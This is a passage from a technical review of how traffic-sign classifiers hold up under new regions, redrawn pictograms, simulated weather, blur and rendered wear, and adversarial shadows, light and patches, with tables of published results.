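| In-domain (TS-1M's own test set) | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Ten targets, average, held out | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Polish signs, held out | 84.6% | 97.2% |
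| Ten targets, average, March 2026 version | 91.5% | 95.8% |
| Polish signs, March 2026 version | 87.6% | 99.3% |
| Rare classes (under 40 test pictures) | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Small crops (under 30 by 30 pixels) | 87.7% | 93.1% |

CLIP had the highest accuracy of all the networks on nine of the ten held-out targets. The exception was GTSRB.

The paper also reports a drive along 1.4 km of university roads, during which a fine-tuned CLIP model classified 34 signs for a map. Zhao and colleagues list the predictions but not their accuracy, so the drive shows that the system's parts work together but provides little evidence about generalisation.

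### Why the held-out score cannot be subtracted from the in-domain one

The gap between the in-domain score and the held-out average suggests that a new region lowers ResNet50's score by 3.6 points and CLIP's by 1.8. For Polish signs alone, CLIP's held-out score is 1.9 points higher than its in-domain score, as if leaving Poland out of the training had helped.

The in-domain and target scores come from different pictures. The in-domain test covers all 454 classes, while each target covers only the classes in its own dataset, with its own mixture of crop sizes. The scores also come from different networks, because each target has its own training run on a smaller set of pictures. If a class occurs only in the held-out region, ResNet50 has no training examples of it and will fail on it, whereas CLIP can still use the class name.

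Zhao and colleagues weight each target by its number of test pictures, so the large datasets dominate the average. In the March 2026 version, ResNet50's weighted average was 91.5%, but a plain average over the ten targets would have been 93.4%. This difference is about as large as the effect that the test is meant to measure.

The in-domain score may also be too high, because the rules for TS-1M's split do not group frames by physical sign as GTSRB's official split does. The team removed duplicates, according to its project page, *Diagnostic Benchmark for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), but this would not necessarily remove neighbouring frames. About 18% of the pictures are in the test set. If each of the 30 frames in a GTSRB track were assigned to the test set independently with that probability, 99.8% of the tracks would have frames on both sides of the split.

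The March results give some evidence that this happened. In that version, the paper described the ten target sets as independent of the training data, but the project page describes them as part of the TS-1M test set. All fifteen of the vision-only networks scored above 99.81% on the German signs, which is what a network built for GTSRB reached in 2015 after training on German signs. Even a very small network designed for phones managed it. It is hard to see how they could have done so without German training pictures, and near-copies of the test pictures are the likeliest explanation. (The German pictures in this test may not be exactly the official GTSRB test set, so the comparison is a little loose.)

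The March figures still allow a fairer comparison than the in-domain score does, because they cover the same ten targets, apparently with related pictures in the training set. If the test pictures did not change between the versions, holding out each region lowered ResNet50's score by 2.5 points on average and CLIP's by 2.3. By this measure the two networks lose about the same amount, whereas CLIP seemed to lose half as much in the simple subtraction. CLIP was roughly four points better both before and after. Most of its 12.6-point lead on Polish signs also existed in March, when the lead was 11.7 points.

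These losses of two to three points combine the effects of losing the region and losing any near-copies. The networks were also still trained on signs from most of the world. A carmaker that trains on one or two countries should expect to lose far more, as the results further down show.

### What CLIP gains from its pretraining

Broad pretraining alone does not enable CLIP to identify traffic signs reliably. Without fine-tuning, and with class names as the only text, it classified 6.6% of the TS-1M test images correctly, which is about thirty times better than guessing among 454 classes but far too low for use on the road. Adding a description of the scene and the traffic rule to each class name raised accuracy only to 9.7%.

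After fine-tuning, CLIP is clearly the best of the networks on foreign signs, but the reason is less clear. The design of its image network is probably not the reason, because three other networks with essentially the same design, pretrained on ImageNet, averaged between 90.1% and 91.3% on the ten targets in March, slightly below ResNet50. A link between pictures and language isn't sufficient either. BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA all have one and averaged about 93%, while ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with no language component, averaged 93.5%. The remaining candidates are the pictures in CLIP's pretraining data and how it learned from their captions. Zhao and colleagues also don't credit the language link alone.

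CLIP was also more accurate than every vision-only network on the in-domain test, so some of its lead is ordinary accuracy rather than effective robustness. A straight line fits the March results of the fifteen vision-only networks very closely, and it predicts 94.8% on the ten targets for a network with CLIP's in-domain accuracy. CLIP scored 95.8%, about one point above the line, while BLIP was about one point below it.

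Also, Polish signs may not have been new to CLIP. Zhao and colleagues removed Polish pictures from the fine-tuning data, but they used the public version of CLIP, and nobody removed Polish signs from its original training pictures. The 6.6% result shows that CLIP could not connect signs with these particular class names, but its image network may still have learned what Polish signs look like.

A classifier that uses text can fail when the text changes. CLIP scored 95.5% when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned and tested it with class names. When they added the scene and rule descriptions only at the test, it scored 67.4% on the same pictures, although the longer texts were more informative to a person. Fine-tuning with the longer texts raised CLIP's score to 95.8%. LLaVA reached 97.0% in this way, the best in-domain result, but this large model processed only 8 pictures a second on a powerful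 graphics card, compared with 294 for CLIP and 434 for ResNet50.

### Rare classes and small crops

Zhao and colleagues took the sets in the last two rows of the table from TS-1M's own test set, so these pictures belong to the distribution that the networks trained on. They measure performance on hard subgroups, and a network could do well on them and still fail on signs from other countries.

Rare classes are those with fewer than 40 test pictures. ResNet50 was 8.8 points less accurate on them than on the whole test set, and CLIP only 2.4 points less. Among the in-domain tests, CLIP's advantage over ResNet50 was largest on these classes, which makes sense if pretraining makes up for a shortage of examples. Given the sizes of the two sets, a class with 39 test pictures would still have about 170 training pictures, though those might show only a handful of physical signs. If frames of the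 same sign are in both the training and test sets, the scores for rare classes are too high as well.

ResNet50 lost 4.9 points on small crops and CLIP lost 2.2. None of the networks did as well on these crops as on the full test set, as one would expect if the crops lack some of the information needed to tell two signs apart. Pretraining on more data can improve a network's guesses, but it cannot recover a digit that covers three pixels.

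### A test in which only the drawing changes

When a classifier fails on Polish signs, the cause could be the drawings, the cameras, the roads or the selection of images. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) isolated the effect of the drawings. They compared three sets of pictograms: the current Austrian set, the current German set, and a new Austrian set that a designer had proposed to make signs easier for people to read.

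The test pictures were based on photographs of 14 signs on Austrian motorways, seven round and seven triangular. A program replaced the pictogram on each sign with that of another class, matching the colours and perspective of the photograph. With mirrored copies, this gave 336 pictures for each set of pictograms, in 24 classes such as "no mopeds" and "warning: children". Each picture also had 250 degraded versions, made by adding one of ten corruptions, such as blur, noise or rain, and lowering the resolution by one of five amounts to imitate distance.

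The degradation was identical for all three sets, down to the individual streaks of rain, so corresponding pictures differ only in the pictogram. The training pictures came from ten of the 14 photographs, the validation pictures from two and the test pictures from the remaining two. The team repeated the procedure three times and trained 108 networks. The figures below are for a network design that had scored 99.66% on GTSRB.

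| Trained on | Tested on | Separate network for each strength (mean of five) | One network for all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | Current Austrian | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| New Austrian | New Austrian | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| German | German | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Current Austrian | German | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| German | Current Austrian | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Current Austrian | New Austrian | 71.5% | 80.2% |
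| German | New Austrian | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| New Austrian | German | 72.6% | 75.3% |

When the networks were tested on signs from the country they had trained on, the choice of pictograms made no significant difference to accuracy, so none of the three sets is inherently hard for a network to classify. Accuracy fell by 15 to 23 percentage points when they were tested on another country's signs, although most people who know Austrian signs would understand the German ones at once. Going from the mildest to the strongest loss of resolution lowered accuracy on the training country's signs by only about five points, but in those tests the networks had trained on images with the same loss of resolution as the test images.

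Training on all strengths together helped in every case, by about one point on Austrian signs and by 1.4 to 8.7 points on signs from other countries. The combined networks had five times as many training pictures, so the experiment does not show whether the variety or the number of pictures helped. A large gap remained, so training on blurred and distant Austrian signs is a poor substitute for having German signs in the training set.

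Adding another drawing style worked somewhat better. Networks trained on both the current Austrian and the German pictograms scored 85.5% on the new Austrian ones, while networks trained on only one of these styles scored 80.2% and 77.4%. When Maletzky and colleagues added the new pictograms to the training set, accuracy on them rose to 98.3%, and accuracy on the other two styles barely fell.

A few classes accounted for much of the loss. Networks trained on German signs correctly classified 82.0% of the current Austrian pictures, but only 1.1% of those showing "no trucks with trailers", which they mostly classified as "no trucks". The German pictogram shows a complete truck with its trailer, while the current Austrian one shows only part of the truck. An analysis of pixel influence found that the German-trained networks relied considerably on the front of the truck. Maletzky and colleagues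 think that a network learns whatever details separate its 24 classes, including ones that are meaningless to drivers, but they note that confirming this would require more experiments.

They have no explanation for another of their results. The new Austrian pictograms look more like the German ones than the current Austrian ones do, with similar line widths and level of detail. Yet networks transferred better between the German and the current Austrian sets, in both directions. A second network design gave the same ordering. An engineer who judges by eye which foreign signs a network will classify poorly may therefore well be wrong.

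The experiment shows, better than any collection of real photographs could, that a change in how a sign is drawn is enough to cause a large loss, even when the camera, weather and road stay the same. The size of these losses is not a reliable forecast for real cars, because all the test pictures derive from one round and one triangular sign, and most manufacturers presumably train on more than one country's signs.

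### Training on two regions and testing on eight

TSCLIP lies between these two designs because it uses real photographs but trains its networks on few regions. Zhao and colleagues took ten datasets, nine national and one worldwide, and kept 46 common classes. No single dataset contains all 46, so they trained on two datasets at a time and tested on the other eight.

| Network | Trained on China and Slovenia | Trained on Russia and the United States |
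|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 51.9% | 65.2% |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 19.6% | 21.1% |
| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 72.3% | 79.6% |
| TSCLIP | 77.0% | 81.4% |

These are the paper's own averages, and some differ from a plain mean of the eight regions by up to three points, which is much less than the differences between the networks. Accuracy also varied widely between regions. After training on China and Slovenia, ResNet50 correctly classified 74.4% of Belgian signs, 33.1% of Turkish signs and 21.2% of American ones. TSCLIP correctly classified 53.7% of the American signs, which is much better but still far too low for a car.

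Ordinary fine-tuning brought most of the gain over ResNet50. It has a known drawback, which is that a network can lose general abilities as it adapts to the training pictures. TSCLIP counters this by mixing some of the original CLIP back in after every pass through the training data. If $\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}$ stands for the weights (the adjustable numbers) of the original CLIP and $\theta_{\text{train}}^{(t)}$ for the weights after pass $t$, training continues from

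$$\theta_{\text{new}}^{(t)} = \beta^{(t)}\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \big(1-\beta^{(t)}\big)\,\theta_{\text{train}}^{(t)}$$

The share $\beta^{(t)}$ shrinks during training and also depends on how well the two versions perform. In the best setting, it starts at a fifth or more and never falls below a tenth. An older method, Wise-FT, mixes the two versions only once, at the end. TSCLIP was 2.5 points better than Wise-FT after training on China and Slovenia and 1.1 points better after training on Russia and the United States. In a separate comparison, about a quarter of the improvement over Wise-FT came from richer text descriptions of the signs and the rest from the repeated mixing. It is a little surprising that adding back a network that gets only a fifth of the signs right helps at all, but its general visual features seem to be worth keeping.

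The choice of training countries mattered as well as the number of pictures. The Russian and American datasets together have about 71,500 pictures, four times as many as the Chinese and Slovenian ones. ResNet50 did better with the larger training set on only three of the six test regions that appear in both experiments. On Belgian signs its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 68.1%, and TSCLIP's fell from 78.7% to 71.1%. Perhaps Slovenian signs are closer to Belgian ones than Russian or American signs are, though the paper does not test this.

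ResNet50 scored 89.0% on TS-1M's held-out targets but between 52% and 65% here, even though this task has far fewer classes. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the most obvious difference is that the TS-1M networks trained on signs from nearly everywhere else. The Austrian and German experiment also suggests that more varied training data helps, since adding a second drawing style to the training set improved results on a third.

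### Shifts that nobody has photographed

Held-out datasets are the best available evidence of how classifiers perform on foreign signs, because the pictures come from real roads and nobody chose them to make a particular classifier fail. However, annotators had to find, box and label each sign, so signs they could not read are likely to be missing. TSCLIP's benchmark also leaves out every class that is not common to many countries, although a driver abroad will meet those signs too.

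A good average over ten target datasets does not show how well a classifier handles conditions that are rare in all ten, such as a foreign sign under wet snow at night, filmed by a new camera model. Even a dataset with a few such pictures would have too few for a useful estimate. Existing photographs also cannot include a sticker designed later to fool a particular classifier.

Maletzky and colleagues faced the clearest case of missing test data. The Austrian authorities might have wanted to know how cars would cope with the new pictograms before putting them up, but no real photographs existed because the signs were not yet on any road. A classifier could only be tested on them in advance with artificially made images.

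## Tests with added weather, blur and rendered signs

Testers can check how well a classifier recognises signs in fog by photographing signs on a foggy day or by adding simulated fog to photographs taken on a clear day. If a sign is not yet on any road, they can render the whole image. They make the edited and rendered images without using a classifier's output, so the images are not selected for causing errors.

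### How a tester adds fog or blur

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, add fog to a camera picture with the formula

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\cdot 255\cdot M$$

where $I$ is the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 255, $M$ is a patchy haze pattern with values between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the fog. If $M$ hardly varies across a sign, the formula shrinks every difference in brightness on it by the factor $1-\alpha$. A black digit with brightness 30 on a white ground of 230 differs from it by 200. The difference falls to 120 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and to 40 at $\alpha = 0.8$, the two ends of the range that Mammen and colleagues use.

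This fog ignores distance. Koschmieder's equation, which *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies to pictures of roads, includes it:

$$I' = t\,I + (1-t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $\beta$ its density and $d$ the distance to the object. With a density of 0.03 per metre, a sign keeps 55% of its contrast at 20 m but only 17% at 60 m.

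Mammen and colleagues simulate horizontal motion blur by replacing each pixel with the average of $k$ neighbouring pixels in its row, with $k$ between 15 and 34. These settings apply to a whole camera image. A sign 30 pixels wide would smear across at least half its width, so the same setting damages a distant sign far more than a near one.

The formula used to darken test images can matter more than how strongly it is applied. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* describes early trials in which a plain brightness shift cut a detector's score at dusk from 0.88 to 0.056. The researchers judged the shift unrealistic and instead raised each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a power and added noise. The power for night is 2.8, which darkens a mid-grey of 0.5 to about 0.14 and leaves black and white unchanged.

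Repeating a test at several strengths gives a failure curve, which plots accuracy against strength. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of corrupted driving videos, uses five fixed strengths (0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a normalised scale) and stores the exact settings with every clip. A carmaker can use such a curve to find the thickest fog in which a classifier still reaches, say, 95% accuracy. Mean corruption error averages over the strengths, so a classifier whose accuracy falls steadily can get the same score as one whose accuracy stays high and then drops sharply.

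### CURE-TSR

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) introduced *CURE-TSR*, a corruption benchmark for traffic signs that researchers still use. Its roughly 2.2 million crops show 14 types of sign and come from video of Belgian streets and from a virtual city built in a game engine. They used Adobe After Effects to add 12 conditions at five levels each: rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure, two kinds of blur, noise, a dirty lens, loss of colour and codec errors (faults in video compression that shift parts of the picture). The virtual images have no haze. The images labelled "real" show real streets and signs, but their rain and other conditions are computed.

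The team set the severity levels by eye. Level 1 leaves signs as visible as before, and level 5 makes small and distant signs almost impossible to see. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) lists the settings, which increase in uneven steps. The noise setting, for example, runs through 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71, so a flat stretch at the end of a noise curve may mean only that the noise hardly increased.

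For the main experiment, Temel and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean Belgian crops. Six combined a standard statistical classifier with grey values, colours or edge directions, and the seventh was a small convolutional network. They tested the classifiers on 3,334 Belgian crops for each of the 60 combinations of condition and level.

Codec errors did the most damage, lowering every classifier's accuracy by at least 30% at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5. However, a codec error can move the sign out of the crop altogether, which makes it impossible to classify. Blur and overexposure came next, with losses of at least 27% under severe conditions. Darkening lowered accuracy by a few per cent at most, because the team normalised the brightness of every picture before classifying it. Loss of colour lowered accuracy by at least 10% for classifiers that used colours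 or edge directions, but hardly affected those that used grey values.

The order of the conditions thus depends partly on the preprocessing and on the levels that the team chose. Level 5 of blur and level 5 of shadow are not measured on a common scale. The differences between classifiers under one condition are better evidence, since all seven were tested on the same pictures.

Temel and colleagues also tried three ways of enlarging the training set. Adding mirrored pictures lowered accuracy by 6.78%, as might be expected when "no left" and "no right" are separate classes. Adding 3,080 Belgian crops with the computed conditions lowered it by 0.45%. Adding crops from the virtual city with similar conditions raised accuracy in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and condition, by about 2% on average.

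The test pictures also had computed weather, so the experiment does not show that training on simulated weather helps with real weather. The gain may be explained by the extra views in the virtual crops, which showed 220 different views per type of sign, whereas the added Belgian crops came from only 20 photographs per type, all already in the training set. Accuracy in haze rose by 2.2% although the virtual crops contained no haze. Temel and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of haze to blur and overexposure, but more varied views would explain it just as well.

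### The 2017 competition

The crops in CURE-TSR come from CURE-TSD, a larger set of 5,733 videos with 300 frames each. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (Temel and AlRegib, 2018) describes the Video and Image Processing Cup, a student competition in which the engineering society IEEE used these videos. The 19 registered teams had to find the signs as well as name them. The winners, from Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, used a network to identify the condition, then cleaned up the frame to suit it. Only 55% of their detections were correct, and they found 32% of the signs. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among the top four teams, severe conditions lowered the share of correct detections by 17 points on average and the share of signs found by 28.

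Temel, Chen and AlRegib then compared the two best systems on the Belgian videos alone. The winning system found 29% of the signs in unaltered video and 6% on average over the twelve conditions, a relative loss of 80%. The runner-up's relative loss was only 22%, but it found just 7% of the signs in unaltered video, and its average over the twelve conditions was also 6%.

The comparison was more useful for diagnosis. When the organisers removed the colour, the winning system found practically no signs and the runner-up hardly changed, so Temel and colleagues concluded that the winning system depended heavily on colour. This would have been hard to discover from ordinary street video, where colour rarely disappears while everything else stays the same.

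### Snow and rain in a 2026 test

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested newer training methods on CURE-TSR. They trained a small network on 19,610 clean crops in several ways and tested it on the dataset's snow and rain images. AugMix, a widely used method, applies random mixtures of standard picture edits to the training images. The "learned weather" methods use a generative model to redraw clean signs with varying amounts of snow or rain. They either choose the weather at random or search for the version that is hardest for the network to classify.

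| Training method | Snow, level 5 | Rain, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial pixel noise | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Learned weather at strength 5, random | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Learned weather at strength 5, hardest | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Performance declined unevenly as the snow became more severe. At level 2, the network trained with adversarial noise still classified 96.6% of signs correctly, with a calibration error of 4.7%. At level 5, its accuracy was below 70% and its calibration error was above 30%. Training with learned weather kept the calibration error near 20% at level 5, which is better but still poor.

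In heavy rain (level 5), networks trained on learned rain at strength 2 did better than those trained at strength 5, with 66.1% for random rain and 70.2% for the hardest. In heavy snow, the stronger training was better by two or three points. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training strength depends on the condition.

AugMix made the network much less accurate in rain than adding no pictures did. This result may slightly understate how well AugMix works, because the team replaced its original loss function with a simpler one for the comparison. Still, variety of the wrong kind evidently does not help. The advantage of learned weather also calls for some caution, because the snow and rain in CURE-TSR come from an effects program, and a model that learns weather from these pictures learns the program's version of it. The network has only two convolutional layers, so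 its accuracies are weak evidence of how CLIP or another large pretrained network would perform.

Mammen and colleagues tested large current models on questions about driving scenes, not on naming signs. Glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that takes pictures and text, from 42.1% to 29.5% on questions about objects around the car. On questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption lowered the accuracy of any of the five models by more than about two points. This does not necessarily mean the models are robust. Earlier benchmarks had found that such models depend considerably on the wording of a question when the picture is poor, and blurring a picture has little effect on a model that makes little use of it.

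### Rendered signs with painted dirt

The conditions in CURE-TSR affect the camera, the light or the air, but the signs still look new. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) added wear to the signs. Its dataset has 105,500 pictures of 211 classes of German sign, 500 for each class, including signs that Germany introduced only in 2020.

Each picture starts as a clean drawing of the sign. A program fades its colours by random amounts and adds grey marks where dirt or the remains of stickers should go. A GAN then turns the marked drawing into a worn surface. The GAN was trained on patches 32 cm square from more than 200 worn signs, so that it would learn what dirt looks like without depending on the shape of any particular sign. It can therefore age a sign that is too new to have aged on the road, but any link between a type of sign and its typical damage is lost.

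The rest of the process follows physical rules. A renderer puts the sign on a pole, lights it with one of 327 panoramas, and in three quarters of the scenes adds a tree that may cast a shadow. Further steps simulate the lens, exposure errors, noise, and motion blur up to 10 pixels long. The dataset records the values used for each image. Sielemann and colleagues rendered everything twice, with Cycles, which traces light rays, and with the faster OGRE.

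To judge the realism, they trained the same type of network on each of several datasets and tested each network on all of them, using the 43 classes of GTSRB. They used CATERED, an older synthetic dataset from the driving simulator CARLA, for comparison.

| Tested on | Trained on Signset (Cycles) | Trained on Signset (OGRE) | Trained on GTSRB | Trained on CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signset (Cycles) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 89.4% | 50.0% |
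| Signset (OGRE) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 87.4% | 48.6% |
| GTSRB | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| CATERED | 84.4% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 86.1% |

Signset's rendered signs work very well as training data. A network that saw no photographs of signs in this training classified 98.3% of the GTSRB photographs correctly, 1.6 points less than one trained on GTSRB itself. Training on CATERED gave 76.4%. Sielemann and colleagues think the painted wear probably explains the difference between Signset and CATERED, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by rendering Signset without the dirt.

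For testing, the opposite direction, from photographs to rendered pictures, matters more. The network trained on GTSRB photographs lost about ten points on the Cycles pictures. Those pictures are evidently legible, since networks trained on Signset classify nearly all of them correctly. The loss could come from dirt, shadows and steep viewing angles, which would also cause errors on a road, or from some peculiarity of rendered pictures that doesn't occur on real roads. At least a small part of the loss seems to come from the rendering, because changing only the renderer moved the score by two points.

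Sielemann and colleagues consider the gap between rendered and real pictures small enough for training, but say that test data has to meet a considerably higher standard, because errors on it must correspond to errors on real pictures in a known way. The renderer also leaves out retroreflection, the property that makes a sign reflect headlight beams back towards the vehicle. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that retroreflection makes signs stand out at night and helps detection, so signs may be harder to detect in rendered night scenes than in real ones.

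### Changing one parameter at a time

A renderer can reproduce a scene with a single value changed. Sielemann and colleagues used this to test how motion blur affects ResNet-18, a standard network, which they had trained on GTSRB. They made three sets of images, one each with no blur, medium blur and strong blur. The network's robustness score, roughly the level of correct classification they could certify with a series of statistical tests, fell from 0.90 to 0.88 to 0.84.

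They also estimated how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer, and calculated the share of the positive contributions that came from the sign rather than its surroundings. This share fell from 0.74 to 0.63 and then 0.58 as the blur increased. At medium blur, the network's accuracy had hardly dropped, but more of the support for its answers already came from the background. These estimates are approximate, and they tested only three strengths of blur. If the pattern holds up, testers could use this share to detect problems before they show in the accuracy.

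Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, applied the method to a simulated drive towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the direction and height of the sun, with three values for each, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction. That gave $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. Five general-purpose detectors looked for the sign, and their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance

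$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. On dry asphalt this is about 25.5 m.

Thick fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather settings. In clear weather, when a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, confidence was still near zero at the dry stopping distance of 25.5 m. It passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 m, which is 12 m too late. A loss of metres is easier to relate to safety than a loss of accuracy on cropped images. The test was too lenient in the rain, because Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry stopping distance, while their own formula gives about 51 m for wet asphalt. The exact distances should not be taken as those of a production car, because the detectors were trained on everyday photographs rather than a sign dataset, and CARLA simplifies the weather.

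### Does the tester find only what the tester expects?

People choose which conditions these tests include, and a classifier can fail under one they left out. For CURE-TSD, the organisers first proposed blur, exposure, rain and snow. Members of an IEEE committee recommended more, and loss of colour, codec errors, dirty lenses, noise, shadow and haze were added during the discussions. The organisers had seen all of these except snow in earlier datasets. The list is sensible, but it omits faded paint, graffiti and bent signs, so a classifier could pass all 60 tests and still fail on any of them. Learning the appearance of dirt from real worn signs, as Sielemann and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people still chose which signs to collect and which effects to model.

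What the tester gets in return is a controlled comparison. Let $c_s(x)$ be the picture $x$ after a corruption of strength $s$. The average loss over $n$ pictures is

$$\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\} - \mathbf{1}\{f(c_s(x_i))=y_i\}\Big)$$

The images with and without added fog have the same signs, streets, crop sizes and mixture of classes, so the tester can attribute the drop in accuracy to fog of that strength. Photographs from a foggy day do not allow this, because the light, traffic and places usually differ as well. Collections of road photographs also reflect people's choices, as the frames discarded from the night-time data of Mishra and colleagues show.

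An error can be attributed to an added change, such as weather or blur, only if the sign's original label is still correct after the change. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest level of the ImageNet corruptions because the object is often no longer recognisable. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test with partly covered British signs, whether a sign stays readable depends on where it is covered as well as how much. Covering it from the bottom up leaves the upper text readable until only about 30% of the sign is visible, while random blocks can hide any part and may wipe out nearly the whole sign at 20% visibility.

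Such tests also apply one computed change to one picture, but bad weather affects driving as well as images. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* found that cars drive more slowly in bad weather, so the camera records each sign in more frames and the tracker has more chances to classify it correctly. Tests on single crops omit this effect, so they may underestimate the whole system's performance. They may also overestimate it in other respects, since CURE-TSR applies its conditions one at a time, while a winter evening can bring darkness, snow and a dirty lens together.

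Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Vassilev and colleagues would have needed 400,000 scenarios if they had used ten values instead of three for each of their five weather settings. They suggest sampling at random instead, or using scenarios that have already caused problems to guide a search for worse ones.

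## Tests with adversarial changes to a real sign

A tester can measure how often snow confuses a classifier by adding patches of it to stop signs at random. To measure worst-case performance, the tester instead tries many positions on each sign and keeps the most damaging one. Researchers have run worst-case tests with stickers, shadows, light, leaves and snow, mostly on pictures of signs and sometimes on printed or real ones.

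### The worst case over a permitted set of changes

The tester first fixes a permitted set of changes $\mathcal{A}$, such as all stickers that cover at most 5% of the picture. Let $a(x)$ be the picture $x$ after the change $a$. The worst-case error is

$$R_{\mathcal{A}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x)) \neq y\}\Big]$$

The worst-case error is the share of pictures for which at least one permitted change makes the classifier wrong. Suppose there are 100 pictures of signs with 1,000 possible sticker positions each, and the classifier fails at exactly one position in 60 of the pictures. A sticker in a random position then causes an error 0.06% of the time, but the worst-case error is 60%.

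Trying every change is usually impossible, so the search follows a smoother quantity, the loss $L$, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class. Developers can also train against the worst case. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the aim of such adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

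where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for a change to the pixels whose size may not exceed $\epsilon$.

A search can miss errors, so the error it measures is only a lower bound on the worst case. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 published defences that turned out weaker than reported when other researchers searched harder. They recommend checking whether a classifier seems more robust against an attacker who knows the network's weights than against one who knows less. If it does, the search was poor, because the informed attacker can do anything the other can.

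### The choice of set decides what is tested

The most studied set of allowed changes lets every pixel change slightly, for example by at most 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. This set is mathematically convenient but has little relevance to roads. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet it usually counts as a large change by this measure. Gilmer and colleagues found no real security problem that required an attacker to be so subtle. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

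Wu and colleagues showed that resistance to stickers depends heavily on which changes a network is trained against. They used LISA-CNN, a small network trained on LISA, a dataset of American signs, and simulated stickers on 40 pictures of stop signs. Networks trained against small pixel changes classified fewer than half of the signs correctly under the stronger searches for stickers that fool the network. Networks trained against a small rectangle, placed and filled in the most damaging way the search could find, classified more than 90% correctly. With only 40 pictures, a measured 90% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 76% to 97%, but the difference between the two kinds of training is too large to be luck. The networks trained against pixel changes did resist those changes much better, so their training had worked, but it did not cover stickers.

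Later tests use changes that look more ordinary. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) change only the edge of the sign, leaving its digits or arrow clear, and report success rates of up to 90%. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) uses realistic damage.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared three sets of altered sign pictures on the same networks. One set darkens part of the sign like a shadow, one brightens it like sunlight or headlights, and one adds a printable patch. They searched for changes that caused errors in LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, a similar older network for German signs, and then tested four larger networks on the same pictures. The table shows the share that these networks classified correctly after ordinary training.

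| Network | Dataset | Unaltered | Light | Shadow | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-34 | GTSRB | 96.1% | 73.8% | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Swin-T | GTSRB | 99.5% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | GTSRB | 99.0% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-18 | LISA | 99.3% | 48.4% | 61.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-34 | LISA | 98.6% | 42.3% | 58.4% | 56.8% |
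| Swin-T | LISA | 98.7% | 40.8% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | LISA | 98.9% | 43.3% | 60.2% | 43.6% |

Patches did the most damage to every network on the German signs, and light did the most on the American ones, so no single set is the hardest for both. These are transfer results, and a search aimed at each of the four networks would probably have found more errors. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave such a search to later work.

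A defence can help against one set of changes and hurt against another. Compressing the German pictures as JPEGs raised ResNet-18's accuracy on patches by 8.7 points but lowered it on shadows by 11.8. Each of the nine standard defences tested lowered accuracy in at least one case. The team's own method, which uses written descriptions of the signs during training, raised accuracy by 1 to 13 points in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and set of changes.

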